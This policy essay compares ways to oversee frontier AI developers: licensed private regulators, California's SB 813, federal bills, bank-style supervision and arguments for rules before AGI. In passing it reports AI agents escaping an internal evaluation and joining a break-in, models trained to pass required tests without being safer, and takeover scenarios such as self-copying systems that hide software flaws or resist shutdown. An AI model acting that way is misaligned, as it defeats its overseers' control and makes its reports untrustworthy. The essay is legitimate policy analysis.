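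Revocation is also a severe penalty. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so private regulators could be slightly too lenient without losing their licences. If one regulator oversaw most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might be afraid to do it. Hadfield and Clark would also let the government impose milder penalties, and they suggest limiting each regulator's market share. They expect rival regulators to report one another for cheating.

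These safeguards need a reasonably large market. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. With only five to ten American frontier developers, four private regulators would have at most two or three clients each. Losing one client could bankrupt a regulator, so it would be reluctant to fail its largest.

Evaluators already depend on developers in awkward ways. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. The investigators relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few evaluators could afford such an investigation without the developer's help, though this dependence doesn't mean METR's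 findings were wrong.

Ball suggests requiring the private regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff can come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards. These rules would not address the fees. Anthropic has suggested a better remedy in a policy framework quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 813* (2026). Government money or a common pool would pay the evaluators, so that none depended on a particular developer. But if developers still chose their evaluators, lenient evaluators would attract more work.

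### Credit ratings, aircraft and brokers

Credit rating agencies are the usual warning about private regulation. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave their highest ratings to many investments built from risky mortgages. The banks selling those investments chose and paid the agencies. Hadfield and Clark also blame the law that shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and what they describe as a lack of formal government oversight.

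Their other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. A licensed private regulator would be more independent than those employees. But Hadfield and Clark also describe the FAA's oversight as grossly underfunded, and government inspectors had reported the problem repeatedly before the crashes. An independent private regulator wouldn't solve that problem if the government neglected to supervise the regulator.

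Self-regulation among American stockbrokers has a better reputation. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation funded largely by its members. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can discipline it. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market.

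The FINRA precedent supports private regulation, but not competition among private regulators, because a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules can't switch to a more lenient regulator. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can expel one without endangering its finances, and the agency that oversees it is large enough to investigate it. A private regulator of frontier AI would have none of these advantages unless the law provided them.

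### The bills and Google's proposal

The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, was close to Ball's plan. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the benefit to developers of certified AI as "civil immunity".

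Legislators gradually removed that benefit. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that certification first gave a developer a defence to claims for injury or property damage, and then only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission and "independent verification organisations", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-person commission could not know enough to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final version dropped the commission too.

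The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to none (LegiScan's *CA SB813*), and became law on 9 September 2026. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will select verification organisations. An organisation will propose its own tests and methods when it applies. Developers may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

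The law therefore includes neither Hadfield and Clark's requirement nor Ball's reward. It could still be useful preparation for compulsory audits. The Assembly committee found that California had repeatedly considered compulsory AI audits and never enacted them. Business groups had complained that auditors lacked common standards and professional oversight. SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, begin to address that complaint. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits eventually. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. Virginia had approved its own framework for verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

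The federal proposal is stronger. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them. The Assembly committee's summary adds that the organisations would work on a twice-yearly schedule and see unredacted documents. They would also judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, whereas the auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a developer has followed its framework. The Center could refer the organisations' findings to the attorney general.

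The draft also included a three-year limit on some state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More worryingly, it would have shielded the verification organisations from liability, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. Hadfield and Clark think the same protection contributed to the rating agencies' failure.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the Frontier Act, on 23 July. It keeps independent audits and would replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk with a national standard, according to Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it.

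| | Who licenses or approves the private body | Must developers use one? | Main benefit to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Each government | Yes | A choice of regulators |
| Ball | A government commission | No | Protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | An audit it can use as evidence in court |
| Great American AI Act draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | Fewer differing state rules |

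In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a single Frontier AI Regulatory Organization that would develop safety standards and oversee yearly audits of developers' procedures. Before a company released a frontier model, the organisation could also check that the company had security measures and a plan for incidents. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the organisation as independent, "federally overseen" and "industry-backed", and the audits as voluntary. Google would leave widely used AI applications to existing laws, updated where necessary.

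A single organisation would stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, as FINRA does for brokers. But brokers have to join FINRA, while a developer could decline the audits in Google's plan. An organisation that relied on the industry's support would also struggle to set a standard that the largest companies disliked. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) criticises how the company defines the problem.

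### What the government would still have to do

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that private verification is much lighter than ordinary regulation. The verifiers need licences, access to company secrets and the power to withdraw certificates, and the state has to back all of these. In his view, the scheme mostly rearranges government oversight around new intermediaries, who would be paid by the companies they judge.

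He would rather control dangerous capabilities than certify whole systems. Developers might, for example, check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do with new account holders, and watch for unusual use. The government would set clear rules against specific misuses. He also fears that a few licensed verifiers would slow the spread of defensive AI tools, which companies and individuals will need to protect themselves.

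Anthropic's tiers of access to its hacking tools resemble Stout's proposal and show that such controls are practical. His proposal is a good rule for a verifier to enforce, but a verifier is still needed to discover which models have dangerous abilities and then check that the controls work. Identity checks also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since no customer was involved.

Stout is right that the state would still have a lot to do. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more of their own technical experts and reliable funding to supervise private regulators. They expect some savings, because officials might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That is a real advantage for AI in banking, hiring or transport, but it largely disappears for frontier AI, which has so few developers that officials would have about as many regulators to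 supervise.

Private regulators could pay higher salaries than the government and charge developers for much of the work. Officials could leave some of the test design and laboratory visits to them, but would need enough skill to repeat some tests, enough access to see what a private regulator had missed, and enough independence to revoke its licence even if its clients were powerful. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a team able to test frontier models. Without such a team, a government would have to rely on private regulators' own claims about the quality of their work.

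## Government supervisors with access and discretion

A government with its own capable team could also watch frontier developers directly. Examiners already watch the largest banks from the inside throughout the year, and Wills wants officials to do the same at AI companies.

His proposal would ban developers from training the largest models without supervision. To get permission to train, they would have to give officials access to the company, whereas a licence to release a model depends on test results. Supervised developers would send officials regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and officials could ask for more whenever something worried them. Officials could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff at any level, all without opening a formal investigation.

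The supervisors would decide what to do next. At first they might only tell one company about a safety practice that had worked at another, and save their stronger powers for serious dangers. They could also require every frontier developer to stagger the release of a new ability, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos Preview, so that the institutions most exposed to it had time to prepare.

Government supervisors working inside OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in might have read the monitoring records and noticed the warning signs that California accuses the company of ignoring or missing. They might then have told the company to stop testing until it had repaired the test environment. But they might also have missed the signs, as bank supervisors have in some bad cases.

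### Few rules, but a lot of power

Officials decide how strict supervision is, and they can make it much stricter without waiting for a new law. It can look light because it starts with few rules, and a company that gave officials no cause for concern might have little to do beyond sending reports and answering questions.

People who ask for "lighter supervision" usually mean that the government should demand less of companies, but supervision in Wills's sense requires far more access than the laws in California, New York or Illinois. A company that refuses that access is not allowed to train a frontier model. Someone who mainly wants the government to leave developers alone should prefer a short list of published rules, because a company can then tell when it has done enough. The government's voluntary testing programme isn't supervision in Wills's sense, because a developer can decline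 to take part.

Supervision can also become lighter without a change in the law. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, warns of "stealth deregulation", in which an agency's leaders keep the rules but tell examiners to enforce them less strictly. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve, one of the main US bank supervisors, planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if examiners find its governance and controls "deficient". In *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* (2026), Seru adds that the Federal Reserve has raised the threshold for enforcement, and fears it will get worse at spotting new risks.

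### What continuous supervision adds

Officials could have all of Wills's powers and still visit a company only once a year. The largest banks get much closer attention. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banks. Such banks send reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet executives regularly, ask unscheduled questions and sometimes examine one subject in depth. A team that stays with a bank learns how it works and whom to ask.

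The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Being on site matters less when the work that supervisors inspect is done on computers, and British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices rather than at the banks.

A permanent team of officials at a frontier developer would want access to whatever the company's own safety staff rely on. This might include records of models' behavior and written reasoning during tests, and versions of the models without safeguards. The officials could repeat a test if its result surprised them.

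Continuous supervision is harder to game than an annual inspection, because a company can't prepare for questions it doesn't expect. It also covers the time between releases, which officials would miss if they became involved only at a product's launch. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

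The expense is manageable only if there are few companies to watch. Assigning twenty officials to each of the five to ten American frontier developers would take 100 to 200 people, compared with the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff of about 3,700 in 2022. Because the officials would be watching companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending threshold would suit this scheme better than Wills's threshold of computing power.

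### When supervision is justified

Wills doesn't think governments should supervise every industry. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow it only if three things are true:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the government's aim;
- the aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion;
- supervision can actually achieve it.

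He concludes that frontier AI passes, because nothing else can both control the dangers and preserve the benefits of innovation.

Banking gives a good reason to think that ordinary rules may not be enough. Tarullo points out that officials can't measure the chance that a bank will fail the way they can measure the pollution leaving a factory. They have to regulate something they can measure, such as the bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses), and banks then adapt to that measure.

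One set of rules required no capital for a promise to lend money on demand if the promise lasted a year or less, but gave longer promises a risk weight of 50%. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its weighted risks, a $100 million promise lasting a year and a day requires

$100 million × 50% × 8% = $4 million,

while the same promise lasting 364 days requires nothing. Banks predictably made a lot of promises lasting just under a year. They were obeying the rule while taking more risk than its authors had expected. The public couldn't see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it.

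Nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so rules have to use substitutes such as computing power, test scores and written policies. Developers can adapt to these. A company might train a model to do well on the required tests without making it safer in other situations, and government officials working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing. This risk is a strong reason to doubt that fixed rules are enough, but fixed rules are not the only alternative to supervision.

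### Making companies manage their own risks

Under management-based regulation, a company must assess the risks it creates, write a plan to control them and follow it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* notes that a government or an outside certifier may have to approve the plan, and that the company faces a penalty if it doesn't write a plan or ignores the one it wrote.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends this approach for AI. It compares fixed rules to the guardrails on a road, which work because the engineers know where the road goes. AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to know its path in advance. For example, if a rule banned the use of data about race, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban could stop its developer from checking whether it had. Coglianese and Crum would still use fixed tests for AI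 with a narrow job, such as controlling a car's brakes. For general-purpose models they prefer a leash, which means allowing some freedom under continued supervision.

One of their own examples shows how that can go wrong. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. An AI company could also have a sensible safety plan that nobody pays attention to.

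The state laws on frontier AI already take roughly this approach, since they make developers write a safety framework and follow it. How well this works depends heavily on the quality of the framework. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reports that developers' early frameworks generally ignored the established literature on risk management. It warns that without a clear limit on acceptable risk, the danger can keep growing as models become more capable, even if the developer follows its framework.

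A regulator could fix much of this by rejecting weak plans and checking whether companies follow the approved ones. To do that well, it would need inside information and the discretion to decide what counts as adequate, which are the two elements of supervision. The main remaining difference between such a regulator and a supervisor is whether officials can act on a danger the plan doesn't mention. This matters a lot for AI because models keep behaving in ways their developers didn't foresee. Wills's claim that only supervision would work is plausible for unforeseen dangers, but less convincing for known ones, such as help with biological weapons, which a fixed testing requirement could cover.

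### How bank examination developed

American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe supervision as a continuing negotiation between bankers and officials over who is responsible for financial risk, rather than just a check on whether banks obey the rules. The government's share of that responsibility became permanent in the 1930s, when it began insuring deposits and so took on part of the cost of bank failures.

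The first federal examiners had too few ways to punish a bank. They could close one that broke the law, but this was a drastic response to a minor violation and deprived the local economy of credit. A bank that was reckless without breaking the law could ignore the examiners' advice. Congress gradually added milder penalties. In 1966 it let the banking agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove officials responsible for them, and in 1978 it added fines. An AI supervisor that could only revoke a company's permission to train models would have the same problem, so it would also need a range of smaller penalties.

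Modern examiners usually rate each bank once a year, from 1 (best) to 5, on six subjects: its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its sensitivity to market changes. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. Examiners can also send a bank a "matter requiring attention", a notice about a particular problem. The notice carries no immediate penalty, but examiners can take stronger action if the bank does nothing.

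### Silicon Valley Bank

These examiners were supervising Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, largely on deposits from start-ups and technology companies. Government insurance left 94% of the money on deposit uncovered, compared with about 45% at banks generally, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

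The bank had put much of this money into long-term government bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. These were almost certain to be repaid, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose. The bank's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 0.75 percentage points at each of four meetings.

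The bank still had far more capital than the rules required, because a bank of its size didn't have to count such losses until it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 its accounts showed $15 billion of shareholders' equity, but at market prices its assets were worth $3 billion less than its debts. On 8 March it announced that it had sold some bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed more capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

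Supervision is meant to catch banks that follow the rules but are still in serious danger, as this one was. The examiners had access to its records, but Tarullo finds that they concentrated almost entirely on how the bank managed its supply of cash and paid little attention to whether it had enough. They were apparently reassured that so many of its bonds were safe from default. When the bank's models produced worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour, and the examiners did not respond quickly. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its final year. When Tarullo asked a former senior supervisor what had gone wrong, the supervisor answered "everything".

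A single disaster can't show how well supervision works in general, especially since the public rarely hears about the failures examiners prevent. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference held with a banking trade group, summarises research with more encouraging results. Examiners typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and they learn things that aren't in public data. Earlier intervention makes failures cheaper for the deposit insurance fund, although it also reduces lending. Tarullo agrees that supervision makes banks safer overall. But three of the thirty largest American banks failed that spring, and he expects such lapses to recur even under leaders who want strict supervision.

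### Why examiners miss things

Tarullo's explanation is mostly about careers. An agency's leaders can't follow everything their examiners do, so they give them a list of priorities. Working through the list protects an examiner from criticism. If she neglects it to pursue an unusual worry, she may annoy her superiors, and the bank may stop taking her seriously if they overrule her. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank's failure usually seems unlikely and distant, while the harm to their careers would be immediate. The leaders drew up the list to make supervision more rigorous, but it can discourage examiners from looking for anything new.

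People also notice much more easily when examiners are too strict than when they are too lenient. A bank will complain about an unreasonable demand, but hardly anyone outside can tell that an examiner overlooked a flawed risk model until the bank gets into trouble. Politicians reinforce the bias toward leniency while the economy is doing well. In 2006 regulators proposed guidance to discourage risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties protested that it would harm growth. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them after large losses on such loans.

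AI supervisors would face all of these pressures. A developer would complain loudly about a delayed release, while the public might never learn about a danger that officials had ignored. The best reason to have a supervisory team is to find unexpected dangers, but a team told to look for cyberattacks and biological weapons might complete its checks and miss a new kind of dangerous behaviour.

AI supervisors would also have less guidance than bank examiners do. Tarullo thinks bank supervisors should protect the balance between lending and safety that the capital rules already set. In the 1960s there were few such rules, and examiners in effect chose the balance themselves, one decision at a time. AI supervisors would be in that position today. Unless legislators said how much risk the public should accept, supervisors would decide it company by company, mostly in private.

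Some of these problems have partial remedies. An agency could set deadlines for deciding on examiners' warnings and record who rejected them. A law could require an independent inquiry after a serious AI incident, as one already does after a costly bank failure. Tarullo's main hope is that AI could search banks' records for problems, since it has no career or morale to damage if superiors dismiss its concerns. This would be awkward for supervisors of AI developers, because the best model would probably come from one of the companies they supervise.

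### Examiners for AI companies

In May 2026, Wharton School professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that bank supervision "offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". They reasoned that banks are too complex for legislation alone and change too quickly for one-time approval, and that frontier AI companies call for similar treatment. Under their proposal, industry fees could fund the supervisor. The Senate would confirm the supervisor's leaders and the president could remove them, but the expert staff would have some protection from everyday political pressure.

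*Experts Everywhere*, a post on a personal blog, attacked the proposal. It blamed incompetent or complacent regulators for failing to prevent recent bank collapses, and warned that officials would leak AI companies' secrets or lose them to Chinese spies. It also argued that experts should advise the government's decision makers, not make the decisions themselves. The bank failures are a fair reason to expect less of supervisors, but they don't show that banks would be safer without supervision. The post also called Congress more adaptable than an agency, which is hard to reconcile with the 35 years it took to settle the meaning of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

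Wills accepts that officials with this much discretion might act arbitrarily. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which applied an undisclosed standard, shows what that could look like. A right of appeal would help if the reviewers were independent. Early in 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a board to settle disputes between banks and examiners. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Seek to Bar OCC Staff From New Supervisory Appeals Board* (2026) reports that banks objected because the agency's own chief examiner would sit on the board. An AI developer would also need a quick decision, since winning an appeal would help little if a rival had already released a similar model.

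Political interference has become harder to prevent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the ruling to end the independence of nearly all federal agencies, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve. A president could therefore press a new AI supervisor to treat a friendly company leniently or delay a critic's product. Protecting the expert staff would help only a little, because the leaders would still set the staff's priorities and decide whether to act on their findings.

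Examiners might also become too sympathetic to the companies. Wills considers this a particular danger in AI because developers can pay so much more than the government. Tarullo doubts that many bank examiners go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, since banks want to hire rigorous people. He cites research suggesting that banks hire former supervisors for their expertise. Familiarity with a company may influence examiners more than the prospect of higher pay. Agencies can move examiners to another company every few years, make them wait before taking a job at a company they supervised, and compare how several companies handle the same problem. But each time an examiner moves, the team loses some of the detailed knowledge that makes continuous supervision useful.

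The supervisor's job could also grow. Wills would limit it to the most serious risks, but bank supervisors have acquired many more duties over time. Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe how their work came to include competition policy, consumer protection and racial discrimination, and discuss whether it should now include climate change. An AI supervisor that also had to deal with privacy and biased hiring software would have less time to look for catastrophic risks. A law can list the permitted subjects, but Congress can add to the list later.

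The blogger's worry about secrets is reasonable, because a supervisor with files on every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce the danger by examining model weights on the company's premises without keeping a copy, but their notes on a model's weaknesses would still be valuable to an attacker. Excluding officials wouldn't make the secrets safe either. Anthropic itself accepts that no developer can yet keep out the most capable state hackers.

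Wills thinks none of these problems is serious enough to defeat the case for supervision. That conclusion is easier to accept for the power to inspect than for the power to stop a release. An official who asks for an unnecessary document wastes some of the company's time, while one who wrongly blocks a model can cost the company a fortune and deprive the public of something useful. Legislators could give supervisors broad access from the start, but let them delay a release only on published grounds, for a limited time and with a quick appeal to somebody outside the agency.

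## The case for rules before AGI exists

Governments could set up supervision, or any other form of oversight, now, or they could wait until they know more about the dangers. Some people think waiting would be a grave mistake, because nobody may be able to control AGI once it exists. Their argument has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. It could cause harm that nobody could reverse.
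3. Laws, and the institutions that enforce them, take years to build.
4. Once AGI exists, its developers or the systems themselves may be too powerful to bring under control.
5. Preparing too early costs much less than preparing too late.

They conclude that rules and means of control must come before AGI.

The case for early rules doesn't depend on AGI being likely in the next few years. If a country needs four years to write a law and build an agency, but will get only one year's clear warning of AGI, it has to start three years before the warning. A government that starts that early may be preparing for something that never happens.

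### From Musk to the Sanders bill

Elon Musk made an early version of the argument. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he called AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and said he was inclined to favour national and perhaps international oversight. In July 2017 he told American state governors that governments usually regulate an industry years after it has done harm, and that with AI, "by the time we are reactive" it would be too late. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, questioned regulating something before anyone knew what it was. Musk replied that the first task would be to learn as much as possible.

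In 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking AI developers to pause, then launched his own AI company, xAI. He has since said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. This is some evidence that a person can believe AI development should slow down and still compete to build it.

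*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, is the best-known academic version of this case. Its 25 authors included several of the most prominent AI researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper calls for outside auditors to have access to frontier models from the start of development, and for governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. It also places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with claims that others can test, showing that their plans keep the risks within limits the government sets.

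Other campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, similarly wants an international ban until someone can prove that superintelligence is safe.

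On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

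The permanent ban goes further than the argument supports. If control has to come before AGI, a reliable method of control would remove the reason for the ban. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is also very broad, because it includes systems that merely "match" human performance across a wide range of tasks. That would cover AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale.

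### Controlling companies and controlling AI systems

People who want AI "under control" before AGI arrives may mean legal regulation or technical control. Legal regulation controls people and companies, since officials can fine a developer, imprison its managers or cut the power to its computers. Technical control keeps an AI system doing what its operators intend, or lets them stop it if it doesn't. Its methods include training, monitoring, isolation from the internet and reliable ways to shut the system down.

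A law can't make an AI system obey. If Congress required every AGI to be controllable, but nobody knew how to build one that was, the requirement would amount to a ban on AGI. If researchers found a reliable method but Congress passed no law, the public would depend on every developer choosing to use it, even if it was slow and expensive and some rivals skipped it.

The argument therefore requires researchers to have working controls before anyone builds a system capable of resisting shutdown, and the law to already stop companies from going ahead without them. Bengio and colleagues ask for both, and want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. When they wrote, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

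If the main fear is that a company will become too powerful, better technical control does not help and could make the problem worse, because the company's leaders would have a very capable system that did whatever they wanted. Only law or some other outside check on its leaders would address this.

### How soon could AGI arrive?

The most important recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

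The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier because of these findings. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human research team working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would certainly count as AGI.

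Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November at under 4%. That is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also a reason to put only limited trust in the new dates. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

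Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are reacting too quickly. He points out that METR studied AI research, and that superhuman AI researchers might still lack the data to master other fields. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up.

His best objection concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli earlier used a more cautious figure of 7, but he calculates that even this would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Under the same assumptions, that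 implies working only about 1.3 times faster.

Results from ordinary work also look less dramatic than benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

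Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He argues that a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events happen that year, and governments should plan the same way. The dissenters give good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027, but the argument for early rules depends only on the claim that it may arrive before governments are ready. The evidence for that claim is now fairly strong.

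### Could governments act afterwards?

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways that people could permanently lose control of AI. An AI system with goals nobody intended might copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, or hide flaws in important software and exploit them later. People might also give up control gradually. A company or army that pays humans to check every AI decision could lose to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to check less. Reversing this would be difficult because the first to resume the checks would be at a disadvantage.

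Narayanan, one of the leading sceptics about imminent superintelligence, expects people to keep more control than this. He argues that even if AI can do every task that researchers know how to specify, humans will still do the work that is hard to specify, which will give them chances to notice problems and intervene. But he makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI systems build their own successors without people, which OpenAI says no company is doing yet. He considers this a more important and practical target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence.

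Governments' record supports the claim that good regulation takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. California passed SB 53 within a year of its introduction, but that law mostly requires disclosure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether companies comply.

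Governments can also start late because people underestimate rapid growth. Winter and Bullock cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or decline, even as the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

A government can act quickly if it already has the power. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models within hours. But it takes years to learn enough to decide well and to set up the public procedures that make such an order fair.

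The June order also shows that the American government could still control a leading developer. The evidence about AI systems is more worrying, since OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents during testing. However, no known incident has left people permanently unable to stop a model. The claim that AGI would be different is a prediction about stronger systems, and it could be proved conclusively only if people had already failed to stop one.

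### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments find it hard to choose when to regulate because people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and daily habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

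One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Officials could address the dust, but they couldn't foresee how completely cities would come to depend on cars.

Officials understand AI's risks better than they did a decade ago, but people also depend on the technology more. When Musk first called for oversight in 2014, some of the most impressive AI systems were learning to play old video games, and chatbots like ChatGPT didn't exist. A detailed safety law written that year would probably have regulated the wrong things. By 2026 officials could study real escapes and break-ins involving AI, but more than a billion people were using it.

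Supporters of early rules stress that AI will be hard to change later, while opponents point to how little anyone knows now. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A developer could follow this advice by keeping a new model on its own computers for a time before deciding whether to publish the weights.

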